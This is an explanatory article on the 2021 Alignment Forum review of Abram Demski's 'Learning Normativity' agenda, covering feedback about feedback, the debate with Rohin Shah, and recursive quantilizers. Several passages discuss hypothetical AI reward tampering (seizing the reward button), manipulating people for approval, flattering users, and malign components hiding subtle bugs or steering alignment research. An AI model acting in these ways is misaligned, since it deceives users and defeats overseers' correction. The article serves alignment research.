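# The 2021 Alignment Forum review of Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity" research agenda

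## The review, its authors and the idea of learning correct behaviour

*Review of "Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda"* assesses a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman published it on 6 June 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss work in progress. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had posted the proposal there in November 2020 under the title *Learning Normativity*. Demski wants AI systems to learn correct behaviour from people even though no kind of human feedback is fully reliable.

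The reviewers called the post a thought-provoking description of difficult open problems about feedback, and they were hopeful about the research. They criticized its main example, human language, for implying a sharper standard of correctness than language has. They also thought that the technical closing part belonged in a separate post, and that Demski should have argued there for the agenda's importance.

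Perret, who posts as Gyrodiot, wrote the text. He warned that his perspective would probably bias it, although Shimi and Collman approved it. He raised the objection about language and has a PhD in AI with a focus on natural language processing.

### An experiment in peer review

The review grew out of a project that Shimi (2021) announced on 16 February 2021 in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*. Shimi wrote that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post on the forum. He and other researchers there tended to comment on whatever related to their own work, rather than provide the thorough peer review that authors in older fields sometimes get. The three reviewers planned to write in-depth reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and use the answers to learn how to review such posts. They hoped this would eventually yield guidelines for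 an official review process. Members of the team behind LessWrong, the forum's sister site, supported the idea, but Shimi stressed that the project was unofficial.

A research agenda sets out problems to work on and reports few results, so it was not obvious that one was suitable for review. When a reader suggested reviewing one, Shimi wondered whether the reviewable part was really the underlying research. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas, but he worried that reviewing them would put too much selection pressure on researchers to choose directions that are clear and easy to justify. He thought early review was most useful where an agenda rests on specific assumptions and arguments. Perret showed some of this caution in the review of Demski's post, finding none of the suggested methods satisfying but adding that they did not have to be, because the document was an agenda.

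The project's first review, of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" by AI forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had gone less smoothly. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the title refers to a trillion-fold increase in computing power. Kokotajlo described what developers could build with that much computing power to help judge how soon AI might transform the world. The reviewers thought the post's relevance depended mostly on whether such an increase was plausible within a short time. In the comments on Shimi, Collman and Perret's *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He argued that if a trillion-fold increase would very likely be enough, then smaller increases, which might arrive soon, become more likely to be enough as well.

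Shimi conceded that he had misread a key sentence. He thought Kokotajlo had placed most of the probability *at* a certain amount of computing, but Kokotajlo had written *by* that amount. Shimi revised his objection, arguing that showing someone could make a thing with a trillion dollars is no evidence that they could make it with a million. Collman then made the disagreement precise with an example using two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3. The other two scores are then 50% likely each, because the second coin has no bearing on the first, whereas scaling up their original chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%. Ruling out the far end of a range therefore need not make the near end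 much more likely. Kokotajlo found a version of this point fairly sensible but doubted that it weakened his case much.

So the exchange did produce the feedback from authors that the project was meant to get, but the published review had misjudged the assumptions of the work it reviewed. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, a LessWrong post about the site's yearly review of older posts, featured the three men's critique, and Kokotajlo wrote in the comments of his "dismay" at seeing it there.

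Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote on the series page, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for AI alignment would look like. The series appears to have ended after two reviews, one of Kokotajlo's post and one of Demski's. The search for a format continued, and *An Alignment Journal* later announced a dedicated journal for the field, with philanthropic funding and an editorial board of alignment researchers.

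### What Demski means by normativity

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly in the sense of the word "should". He does not define it formally. He contrasts it with four familiar ways of teaching a machine what to do, and the reviewers examined these contrasts to see whether he was describing anything new.

In value learning, a system infers what people value and then acts to bring about as much of it as possible. Demski objects that norms are "the result of a complex negotiation between humans" and need not maximise any set of values. People in Britain drive on the left, for example, but hardly anyone values the left side of the road for its own sake. Perret accepted the contrast because he saw values and norms as different kinds of thing to learn. He cited the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who describes norms as expressing what *not* to do and also treats them as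 something people work out among themselves. Shah's account supports Demski's view of where norms come from but is narrower in scope, because Shah was mainly interested in prohibitions that would prevent catastrophe, whereas Demski's "correct behaviour" extends to writing and reasoning well.

Imitation learning means copying what people do. Human behaviour contains a lot of information about norms, but people also break their norms, and a perfect imitator would break them too. The reviewers did not dispute this distinction between copying behaviour and learning norms.

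The other two contrasts are with approval and rules. An approval-directed system picks the action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. Demski thinks systems should interpret "good" and "bad" in something like this way, rather than as a reward to maximise, but he adds that the overseer's approval can be mistaken. He says much the same of rules, which very likely apply in typical cases but may fail in others. The reviewers agreed that normativity differs from both, but for a different reason. On their reading, approval and rules each provide one level of feedback, while normativity also takes in feedback *about* the approval or the rules, as when a supervisor admits to having approved something too hastily. Demski's reason is simpler, and his contrast survives even if learning at many levels proves unworkable, because a system could treat approval as fallible evidence without ever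 receiving feedback on it.

The four contrasts share the idea that no single source is fully reliable. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations are imperfect, and even dictionaries can contain spelling errors. Feedback is also sparse but varied, covering how people should think as well as how they should act.

The reviewers classified the post using Shimi's scheme for sorting alignment research, which reduces the whole problem to "make AIs well-behaved". Researchers can study what kind of AI systems people will build, study what "well-behaved" means, or try to solve the problem once they have settled on answers to both. Perret put Demski's work squarely in the second category, since its main contribution is a list of properties that an aligned system should have. Only the technical section at the end might count as an attempt at a solution.

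The reviewers also criticised Demski's case for that list. He had argued that the properties point at something useful, but not that safety depends on them, so a sceptic could dismiss them as "nice to have". The reviewers noted that he had since made that argument in another post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). In it, Demski says that he had been satisfied with the properties but not with his explanation of why they were important.

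### Language as the example

Demski's main example is how people learn a language. There is, to some degree, a right way to use a language, which he calls correct usage. A child learns it from speech and writing that contain many mistakes, and so has to work out which examples to discount. This resembles machine learning from unlabelled data, except that the learner also has a notion that some of the data is wrong.

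People are also better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. Someone who says a sentence badly can often hear the mistake and fix it. Demski thinks this could let systems improve on their teachers, because a learner that can spot its own errors can correct itself.

Native speakers apply the grammar of their language fluently but cannot state it in full, and linguists have spent careers trying to write it down. The rules people do know are useful, but they never seem to cover every case, and children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them grammar. Demski concludes that "nothing is ever 100%". Common usage, speakers' judgements and explicit rules are all good evidence of what is correct. Nearly everyone learns correct usage even though it can differ from each of them.

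Demski adds that people could recognise superhuman performance at language if they saw it. Spelling and grammar would be perfect, arguments would be clear and correct, general knowledge would be broader and more accurate than any person's, and the writing would be more creative and exciting than human authors'. In 2020 he argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, should never exceed human performance because it learned only by imitation. Developers have since added training on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, and the resulting models outperform people at many kinds of work.

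The reviewers' main objection, argued by Perret, is that language as a whole has no single ideal of correct usage. News organisations have different rules for how writers treat facts, and what fiction readers accept varies by genre and by reader. The idea of superhuman grammar makes sense, but creative or compelling writing has norms that are not extensions of grammatical rules. A system that surpassed people at language would therefore be better than them at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, rather than closer to one perfect way of using words.

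This is well supported as a description of norms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* says that norms usually depend on context, so hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* adds that norms vary between cultures and some apply only to certain members of a group.

Behaviour can still be correct or incorrect when the standard depends on context. There may be no answer to whether a sentence is correct in general, even when there is an answer to whether it is correct in a news report, and a learner can treat the context as part of the question. Demski's observations all still hold once the context is specified. In news writing, for example, reporters break the norms, editors catch mistakes more easily than they write flawless copy, and no style guide covers every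 case.

The objection is stronger against Demski's signs of superhuman performance. Whether a novel is exciting depends on the reader, and two people can disagree about the same thriller without either being wrong. Specifying the context more narrowly will not always resolve the disagreement. For qualities like these, the reviewers' picture of many tasks and many standards is better.

The reviewers also claimed more than their argument needed. Perret wrote that rules for correct usage do not exist, and that attempts to establish them are prescription, usually with a social or political aim. That fairly describes a campaign against split infinitives, but not the work of linguists who record what speakers already do. English speakers say "a big red ball" and balk at "a red big ball", though few could explain why and no campaign made them do it. The reviewers themselves granted that fluent speakers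 recognise correct usage. If so, a machine has something to learn, whether or not anyone can write it down.

Shimi had raised a related doubt in a comment on *Learning Normativity* months before the review. He asked whether the gaps in the rules come mostly from changes in language. If French stopped changing, he suggested, the Académie française, the official authority on the language, could probably produce a pretty good set of rules for it. Demski replied that he had not been thinking about change, and that the problem would remain even if English were frozen today. Usage statistics would still represent the rules imperfectly, and people would still be unable to state them all and would make mistakes when they tried. He added that speakers who reflected on their own standards would probably want the language to stay adaptable, which makes change part of the norm.

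Demski's reply answers Shimi's doubt, which was about variation over time, but not the review's later objection, which is about variation between contexts at a single moment. Even if English stopped changing, different standards would still apply to newspapers and novels. Demski could have extended his last point by saying that the norms of a language include norms about which standard applies where, but he did not do so in that exchange.

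The reviewers thought the flawed example distracted from "otherwise valid concerns about uncertain feedback". They suggested that a recent DeepMind paper on language agents might offer cases where superhuman performance is easier to define.

### Learning without a gold standard

Those concerns start from what statisticians call a gold standard, a measure that researchers consider accurate enough to treat as the truth when judging other answers. A radiologist's diagnosis, for example, might be the gold standard for testing software that reads scans. Demski wants systems that can learn even when no measure is accurate enough to be treated this way.

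In principle, Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, can already do this. A learner can use data about one thing to update its beliefs about another, without needing a perfect measure of the truth. But it must start with the right prior, meaning the right probabilities before any evidence arrives. Demski thinks that learning the prior from people would get a system "99% of the way", and leaves open whether that would be good enough for safety. Imitating people cannot supply the rest, because people do not fully endorse their own reactions.

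Demski divides the problem into two parts. One is that no type of feedback is perfectly trustworthy. Two existing techniques help with this, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose a system assigns a 20% probability to the claim that a photograph shows a cat, and a person then labels it "cat". If the system treats the label as certain, its probability rises to 100%, and no later evidence can lower it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of exactly 1.

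A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, lets the person specify where the belief should end up. If the person says 90%, the belief becomes 90%, whatever it was before. With virtual evidence, the person specifies only how strongly the label counts. If the label counts 9 to 1 in favour and the system started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. The two methods would have agreed only if the system had started at 50%.

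Both the Jeffrey update and virtual evidence let the system revise its belief later. If it finds evidence that counts 10 to 1 against a cat, the belief falls from 90% to about 47% under the Jeffrey update, and from 69% to about 18% under virtual evidence. The methods differ when a second, independent person gives the same label. Virtual evidence raises the belief from 69% to about 95%, while a second Jeffrey update to 90% leaves it at 90%.

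Demski prefers virtual evidence because a Jeffrey update depends on the person naming the right probability, which he expects to be "a pretty big problem in practice". With virtual evidence, people need to judge only the direction and strength of the evidence they give the system. But someone still has to choose the 9, and neither method lets the system discover that it misunderstood the label.

The other half of the problem concerns the loss function, the formula that measures a learning system's error, which training tries to minimise. If no feedback is perfect, no one can write down a formula that perfectly captures what people want, and if the machine learns the formula instead, that learning must itself be scored somehow. This is part of outer alignment, the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what people want. Demski regards inner alignment, ensuring that the trained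 system pursues the objective it was given, as a separate and perhaps even more pressing problem.

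## How the agenda handles feedback about feedback

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski sets nine requirements for a system that learns without a gold standard. Three are main requirements, and each comes with two more.

| Main requirement | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Uncertain feedback; reinterpretable feedback |
| No perfect loss function | Learning at all levels; sharing between levels |
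| Process-level feedback | Whole-process feedback; learned generalisation |

A system could meet the main requirements without meeting the further ones. For example, it might cope well with wrong labels without giving people any way to say how sure they are.

### Reinterpreting feedback

Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence already let people give uncertain feedback that the system can later overrule. Reinterpretable feedback also requires the system to revise its interpretation of earlier feedback. Demski's example is a person whose feedback is worse right before lunch. Suppose a system has counted every "cat" label as 9 to 1 evidence, then learns that labels from just before lunch deserve only 2 to 1. If it gave a photograph a 20% chance of showing a cat before receiving such a label, its belief should now drop from 69% to 33%, although nobody has told it anything new about that photograph.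 Virtual evidence alone does not make this correction, because each label keeps the strength the person gave it.

The categories behind the labels can also turn out to be poor. A system might drop "fruit" and "vegetable" as categories that aren't useful, but it should keep what it learned from labels that used them. Everyday words can also be ambiguous. People who call something "weird" often mean it is unusual and sometimes mean it is bad. Demski wants the system to consider several interpretations of each piece of feedback and learn which one people meant.

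### Why the levels never end

Feedback about feedback creates a problem for training, which normally needs a fixed loss function. Suppose a company wants a system to answer customers' questions well. Its engineers could express that goal as a formula that rewards closing enquiries quickly, but the system might then close them without answering. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once it becomes a target.

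The engineers could instead have the system learn what a good answer is from customers' ratings, but they would then have to specify how it should learn from a rating. If they get this wrong, the system may flatter customers or tamper with the records. Even if it can do neither, it may misread the ratings because, as alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. A customer who gives a false answer five stars may have enjoyed hearing it, or may not have noticed that it was false.

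Armstrong's remedy is to give the learner the right background assumptions, such as that customers want true answers but often cannot check them. If the engineers do not know which assumptions are right, the system could learn them from people as well. But the engineers would then need a loss function for this learning, which raises the same problem again.

Demski thinks each move from feedback to feedback about that feedback helps, because people can provide a rough loss function and useful feedback at every level. But there is always another level, so he wants the system to learn at all of them and treat none as final.

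Demski proposes to "collapse all the levels into one learner", which applies what it learns at one level to the others, because an endless series of separate learners would be hopeless. For example, Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is a sensible starting point both for guessing what a customer wants and for choosing between theories of how to guess. Demski does not think Occam's razor is enough on its own. In a follow-up post, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), he added that the warning signs of a harmful process hidden inside the system are the same at each level.

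Sharing information across levels also matters because people can give explicit feedback on only a limited number of them. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that without sharing, the higher levels would stay highly uncertain, and a system that is very unsure how to learn can learn almost nothing at the levels below.

### Feedback on reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a wrong method. A teacher who marks only answers will never correct that method, whereas process-level feedback lets people correct it.

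Demski thinks feedback about feedback is necessary to stop a system from tampering with its reward or manipulating people. Shimi asked in the comments whether this was an established result. Demski had looked for a citation and found none, but he explained his reasoning. Suppose a system builds a model of where its reward comes from. The model that best predicts the reward correctly traces it to the physical reward button, which gives the system a reason to seize the button. People would prefer a model that traces reward to their values, even if it predicts slightly less well. Feedback on the system's reasoning could favour that model in a way that more reward data will not.

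Manipulation raises a similar problem. A system may predict people's feedback very accurately by assuming that they value whatever their feedback indicates. It would then treat approval gained by manipulating someone as being as genuine as any other. People could tell the system directly that this reasoning is wrong. This is a plausible argument that feedback on results is insufficient, but it doesn't show that people could recognise the bad reasoning when they saw it.

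Whole-process feedback also covers the part of the system that handles corrections. If a separate overseer did this job, it might have the wrong goals, and nobody could correct it. Demski therefore wants a single level that accepts feedback about itself.

The remaining requirement, learned generalisation, is that the system draw wider lessons from corrections, since people cannot inspect every line of reasoning. Demski uses Solomonoff induction to show why this is hard. This idealised prediction method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of its data and gives shorter programs higher starting probabilities. Programs that begin with the same code form a family, and that code can affect everything after it, even by changing the programming language for the rest of the program. If one program turns out to be malign, it makes sense to become more suspicious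 of its family.

Bayes' rule instead makes programs related to a malign one more probable when the malign one is ruled out. Suppose there are three programs, A at 40%, B at 20% and C at 40%, and that A and B share an opening. A person discovers that A is malign and rules it out. B and C together hold only 60%, so the system divides each by 0.6 to bring the total back to 100%. B rises from 20% to 33%, and C from 40% to 67%. The combined probability of A and B falls from 60% to 33%, but only because A is gone.

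To lower B, the system needs beliefs about which kinds of program tend to be malign. Engineers could add a second set of hypotheses to make these judgements, but those hypotheses might be malign too, and nobody could give feedback on them. Learned generalisation therefore seems to need an extra level, but whole-process feedback requires that people be able to correct every level.

A reader of *Four Motivations* doubted that handling feedback about feedback was very difficult, and suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, corrects them, and occasionally corrects itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years to solve, but he did not see how the probabilities would work. The system's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on how far it already trusted that hypothesis. New evidence for one hypothesis would also change the probabilities of all the others that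 the hypothesis favours or opposes, which seems to conflict with Bayes' rule. He thought that each requirement might have an easy solution, but that the solutions might not fit together.

Even a working theory would leave practical obstacles. People would need tools to see what a system is doing before they could judge its reasoning. The system would also have to run malign programs to evaluate them, and even a program assigned a tiny probability can do damage when it runs.

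### The reviewers' three objections

Jérémy Perret and his co-reviewers praised Demski for separating unreliability in feedback, in values and in learning processes. Each kind has its own endless series of levels. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind may not help with the others. For example, giving less weight to labels that people provided before lunch does not fix a formula that rewards flattery.

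The reviewers then objected to three ways that Demski suggests of dealing with these series.

One way to handle unreliable feedback is to learn a mapping from the feedback people give to what they mean. The reviewers thought that this restates the problem, because the system would have to learn the mapping from feedback that is also unreliable. A proposal from alignment researcher John Wentworth in the comments on *Learning Normativity* supports their objection. Wentworth suggested that the system assume a person chose their feedback to communicate something, much as players do in the word game Codenames. A player who hears the clue "blue" may guess "sky" and "sapphire" rather than "sky" and "water", because "weather" would have been a better clue for the second pair. Demski replied that this builds in one model of communication, which the system could never revise, and Wentworth largely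 agreed.

Still, the reviewers were too dismissive. Comparing imperfect sources can reveal their errors. A system could discover the lunch effect by comparing labels from different times of day, even if it fully trusted none of them. This fails only when all the sources share the same error. Demski had also already acknowledged the difficulty when he used the mapping to introduce the problem of the missing loss function.

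The reviewers objected to collapsing the levels into one learner, asking what would then give feedback on how the system applies a general principle such as Occam's razor. Demski answers that people would give it as they give any other feedback, for instance by telling the system that it is oversimplifying their motives.

The reviewers' other point is harder to answer. They wrote that collapsing the levels can work only if the levels contain a finite amount of useful information in total, so that higher levels do not keep becoming more relevant. An infinite series of levels could meet this condition. If each level mattered half as much as the one below, all the levels above the tenth would together matter only as much as the tenth. But Demski gives no reason to expect importance to shrink like this, and a mistake about how to learn can affect everything a system learns afterwards.

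The last suggestion is a level that accepts feedback about itself. The reviewers accepted that this would stop the regress but said the outcome would depend heavily on the system's initial prior, and that different self-examining systems might reach different conclusions about norms. I think this is their best objection, and Demski largely shares the worry. He says the system has to start out benign, because a malign one could interpret people's corrections in malign ways. He hopes for a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which a system would correct itself towards what people want. For this to work, only systems that start within the range have to reach the same conclusions. But nobody knows how wide the range is or how to tell whether a system is inside it.

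The reviewers' remark that an agenda's methods need not be satisfying is fair up to a point. An agenda can leave its problems open, but readers need some reason to think the problems can be solved together. Demski seems to have thought so too, because he included a proposed system partly for fear that his requirements would otherwise look "simply impossible".

### Are the requirements necessary for safety?

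The reviewers complained that Demski had not shown that the requirements were critical for safety, and they were mostly right. He had given a safety argument for process-level feedback, but he had not explained why a safe system would need to meet all nine requirements. *Four Motivations*, which he had posted by March 2021, offers four ways to connect the requirements.

One argument for the agenda starts from outer alignment, where strong optimisation magnifies any error in a formula for what people want. Learning values leads to the same problem one level up, because optimisation also magnifies errors in how the system learns. The system should therefore learn at every level, which requires it to share what it learns between levels and to be able to reinterpret feedback.

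The agenda's requirements are meant to keep human mistakes correctable, whether they occur in feedback, in formulas or in the design of the system itself. Demski notes that people who write a formula mean it as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine treats it as exact. Whole-process feedback would let people change even the system's basic way of working, and learned generalisation would help the system avoid similar errors before anyone points them out.

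Demski also argues that inner alignment needs a theory of process-level feedback as rigorous as existing theories of learning. Engineers can already penalise a neural network for some kinds of behaviour, but they have no general theory of how it should learn from criticism of its reasoning. The other requirements follow from trying to build such a theory, although imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions matter less here.

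The remaining argument is purely theoretical. Solomonoff induction has guarantees about how well it predicts observations, but no comparable guarantees about how well it learns from feedback on its hypotheses. Demski wants to extend learning theory to cover as many types of feedback as possible.

The arguments from outer alignment, human error and inner alignment make a reasonable case that the requirements would improve safety. The argument from learning theory gives theorists a reason to be interested but has little to do with safety. None of the four shows that a system meeting fewer requirements would be unsafe, so the reviewers gave *Four Motivations* too much credit when they treated it as supplying the missing argument.

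### The debate with Rohin Shah

Shah, who summarised new research in the Alignment Newsletter, had challenged Demski on this point before *Four Motivations* appeared. In January 2021 he posted a draft of his opinion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, saying he was not convinced that AI systems needed to learn at all levels and doubted that people could give good feedback at the higher ones. He wrote that people thinking about abstract principles often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

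Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but he wanted a system that could use feedback at any level without requiring it at every level. Shah asked what the point was if the feedback never came, and whether Demski would accept a system with only five levels if people could give no useful feedback at level six or above.

Demski said the answer depended on why people failed. If they could not keep six levels in mind, he would want the system to work out what they would have said with better working memory, rather than copy their confusion. He also pointed out that much feedback, such as advice on how to reason about probabilities, applies at every level from the start. This is a good reason not to limit the number of levels in advance, but having no limit leaves the system to extrapolate where people are least able to check it.

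Shah also saw a dilemma in letting a system revise how it interprets feedback. If early feedback shapes the interpretation of later feedback, early mistakes could become permanent. If the order of feedback makes no difference, he did not see how the system could improve its interpretation over time. Demski proposed restarting training whenever new feedback arrived. The system would first interpret all the feedback naively, then use what it had learned to reinterpret it all, and so on. He admitted that this would be impractical and meant it only to show that the dilemma was avoidable. Shah still thought that early feedback could lock in a bad interpretation, and the two left the matter unresolved.

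Shah and Demski came closer to agreeing on whether a fixed interpretation of feedback could be good enough. Shah's example was Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βv), where v is its value to the person and the positive number β measures how reliably they choose well. Demski objected that the model always treats the most common choice as the most valuable one, even where most people get things wrong.

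A well-known puzzle illustrates his objection. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 70% of people say 10 cents and 30% say 5, a system using the model will conclude that people prefer the wrong answer.

Shah "totally" agreed that the model would eventually fail, and said developers should update it as systems became more capable. He also argued that a simple training method can produce a system with a more sophisticated understanding than the method contains. For example, a language model trained with Boltzmann rationality could still learn to interpret instructions by what people mean. This is a serious challenge to Demski because learning at many levels might emerge without anyone designing for it. Shah acknowledged that developers would still have to check whether the model had learned the intended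 concept.

The deepest disagreement was over whether a method has to work for systems of any capability. Shah rejected that standard and preferred methods whose failures people could notice and fix before going further. For example, a system might act freely only in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe default everywhere else. A list that was too short would make the system less useful but not dangerous. Shah expected a fixed interpretation to be adequate even for systems far better than people, which could then help design their successors.

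Demski thought that a system only slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could already do great harm, perhaps by subtly steering alignment research. He also expected developers to tire of improving each level by hand and want to automate the process, in which case he was just "looking ahead in the curve".

About a month after Shah's first comment, Demski conceded that he had not yet done "a good job of explaining why all the desiderata are important". He had not thought much about whether the requirements were necessary when he wrote them, and he was more interested in whether meeting them would be sufficient. He also thought it quite plausible that the agenda would contribute little to several important alignment problems.

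Shah then asked Demski to imagine developers building a system five times as intelligent as a human. They could inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help examine it. Shah thought any bad behaviour that got past these checks would probably have little effect. Demski replied that developers might not know how intelligent the system was. GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of people, which suggested to him that it was more capable than its ordinary answers indicated. Shah withdrew the figure and said he expected safety techniques to keep working through many orders of magnitude of growth in computing power, model size and data.

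In his reply, Demski identifies a weakness in Shah's plan, since developers who underestimate a system may rely on checks that are too weak for it. But learning at every level would not necessarily be safer, because developers who cannot tell how capable a system is may also be unable to tell whether it is reinterpreting their feedback correctly.

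## Recursive quantilizers, the agenda's first attempt at a solution

Demski built his proposed system from quantilizers, cautious optimisers that Jessica Taylor introduced at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An ordinary optimiser picks whichever option scores highest, which is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that trades shares to make money, with no regard for whether it crashes the market.

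A quantilizer has three inputs: a value function that scores the options, a safe distribution that gives the probability of each option before any scoring, and a fraction q. The safe distribution might be based on how often human traders would choose each option. The quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the safe distribution.

Suppose human traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would crash the market. The probability of catastrophe under the safe distribution, c, is 0.1%. If q is 10%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans its value function ranks highest. Even if the disastrous plan ranks first, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, whereas an ordinary optimiser would choose it every time. In general, the risk is at most c/q. Engineers willing to tolerate a 1% risk would therefore set q to at least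 10% here.

This bound holds however bad the value function is, and nobody has to know which plan is disastrous. But it depends on the safe distribution actually being safe, and it covers only a single choice. If a system makes two choices, each from the top 10%, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as it was under the safe distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

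### Quantilizers that choose for other quantilizers

Quantilizers suited Demski because they do not rely completely on a value function, and he assumes that nobody can write a perfect one. But people still have to supply the three inputs and could get any of them wrong. In *Learning Normativity*, he proposes that the system learn all three by using more quantilizers to choose them. Further quantilizers choose the inputs for those quantilizers, and so on.

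Every quantilizer in this scheme selects the same type of object, which Demski calls a "unified type for all arguments". Each object bundles an output (such as a plan or a piece of text), a value function, a safe distribution and an optimisation setting, q. In practice, the bundle would be a program or neural network that can produce all four, because a table of every possible score would be too big to store.

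Each quantilizer takes three bundles and selects a new one, using the value function from the first, the safe distribution from the second and the setting from the third. The three bundles can themselves come from other quantilizers, which produces a tree. A tree with five levels begins with 243 bundles, which the system draws independently from a starting distribution.

Demski wants a tree so large that another level would make no difference. Similarly, once every order of a deck of cards is equally likely, another shuffle keeps them equally likely. For the tree, this means reaching a stationary distribution over bundles. If the system draws three bundles from this distribution and runs a quantilizer on them, the new bundle follows the same distribution. The user can then draw one bundle and use its output.

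A stationary distribution is not necessarily good. If a harmful bundle's safe distribution contains only copies of that bundle, a system that starts with nothing else will select it again every round. Demski expected "lots of crazy fixed points" and planned to avoid them through the choice of starting distribution.

The system learns by revising its beliefs about which starting distribution to use. When people object to a bundle, the system lowers the probability of starting distributions that tend to produce it. Suppose it considers two distributions equally likely, and one leads to a bad answer 30% of the time and the other 10%. If it weights each by how often it avoids the bad answer, their probabilities become 44% and 56%.

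The system has to consider whole distributions because bundles interact. Demski compares this to flipping a coin twice and checking whether the results differ. They never differ for a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails, but they differ half the time for a fair coin. A mixture of two kinds of bundle can similarly produce results that neither would produce alone. This means learning takes a lot of computation, because the only method Demski had was to build a large tree and run it many times for each starting distribution.

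He counts this as learning at every level because people can direct feedback at any part of a bundle. In the case of a company's customer-service system, they could:

- label an answer as false, which counts against bundles that contain it;
- say that accuracy matters more than speed, which counts against bundles whose value functions reward quick replies;
- provide examples of good human replies, to test the bundles' safe distributions;
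- correct how one bundle's value function scores another bundle's safe distribution.

Value functions can also examine the code of other bundles, so people can teach the system to give suspicious code a low score. All this feedback changes beliefs about the same starting distribution, which the whole tree depends on. A correction at one level can therefore affect the others, although Demski did not show that it would do so in the right way.

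### How Demski scored the scheme

Demski assessed the scheme against his own nine requirements.

| Requirement | Demski's assessment |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain feedback | Not specified, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at all levels | Very significantly addressed |
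| Sharing between levels | Significantly addressed |
| Process-level feedback | Significantly addressed |
| Whole-process feedback | Somewhat addressed |
| Learned generalisation | Significantly addressed |

Some of the better scores are based more on hope than on results. For example, Demski admitted that he had not really discussed how sharing between levels works, but he thought it could work well.

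He considered the lack of reinterpretable feedback the most serious problem. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities of bundles, and that translation is permanent. Suppose the system learns that people label photographs carelessly before lunch. Its bundles might use this knowledge in their judgements, but the careless labels' effect on the starting distribution would not change. The system learns how to learn only in a shallow sense, because its better understanding of people does not change how it responds to their feedback.

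The other main failure is that malign bundles at the start of the tree could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. By the time the distribution settles, the bundles that caused the damage would be gone, so people would have nothing to object to. People could remove malign bundles from the starting distribution directly, but the system would learn little from this, because no earlier bundle selected them and so there is no pattern of bad selection to avoid.

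Demski's one possible solution was to consider only starting distributions that are already stationary. A malign bundle present at the start would then also be present later, and feedback against it would count against whatever helps to select it. But he did not know how to find such distributions without running possibly malign code.

### Wentworth's alternative

John Wentworth, who proposed treating feedback as an attempt to communicate, had worked on the same problem a few years earlier. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) explains his proposal in full.

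For example, in a game close to one in his post, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and Bob has to guess which. She can say only "red", "round" or "blue". If she says "red", the literal meaning leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely. But if she had the circle, she would have said "round", which identifies it, so Bob concludes that she has the triangle. Formally, he multiplies the literal probability of each object by the probability that Alice's message would be the best choice for that object. This gives ½ × 1 for the triangle and ½ × 0 for the circle. Repeating the reasoning changes nothing, so here too an endless series of levels (what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks, and so on) settles at a fixed point.

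People do not choose their words this perfectly, so Wentworth would replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of a human. The system could also treat its own source code as a message. If it found a bug, it could infer what the programmers had meant to write and do that instead. Wentworth hoped a system that started close enough to what people intended would correct the remaining errors. But he wrote that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment", because engineers would still need a good enough model of people and a way to point the system at their values.

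Demski acknowledged that his scheme entirely lacked the idea that people are trying to communicate. But he objected to building in a fixed model of communication, so he preferred to work out what learning at every level means first and then teach the system about communication. He granted that treating source code as a message might let the system revise even a built-in model of communication, but he thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth conceded that there was "essentially no theory" of how a system could revise that model.

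Demski's scheme had a structure for learning at many levels but no way to reinterpret feedback within it. Wentworth's proposal lacked such a structure but described how a system could reinterpret what people tell it.

### The second version

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, posted on 2 December 2020, Demski tried to fix both main failures. He replaced the bundles with question-answering systems, which people can ask for a safe distribution, a value function or the answer to their actual problem. People provide the first safe distribution and loss function, and a quantilizer uses these to select a new set of systems. Those systems provide the inputs for the next round, and the process repeats until another round adds nothing. No system evaluates itself, so an independently chosen one may catch its mistakes.

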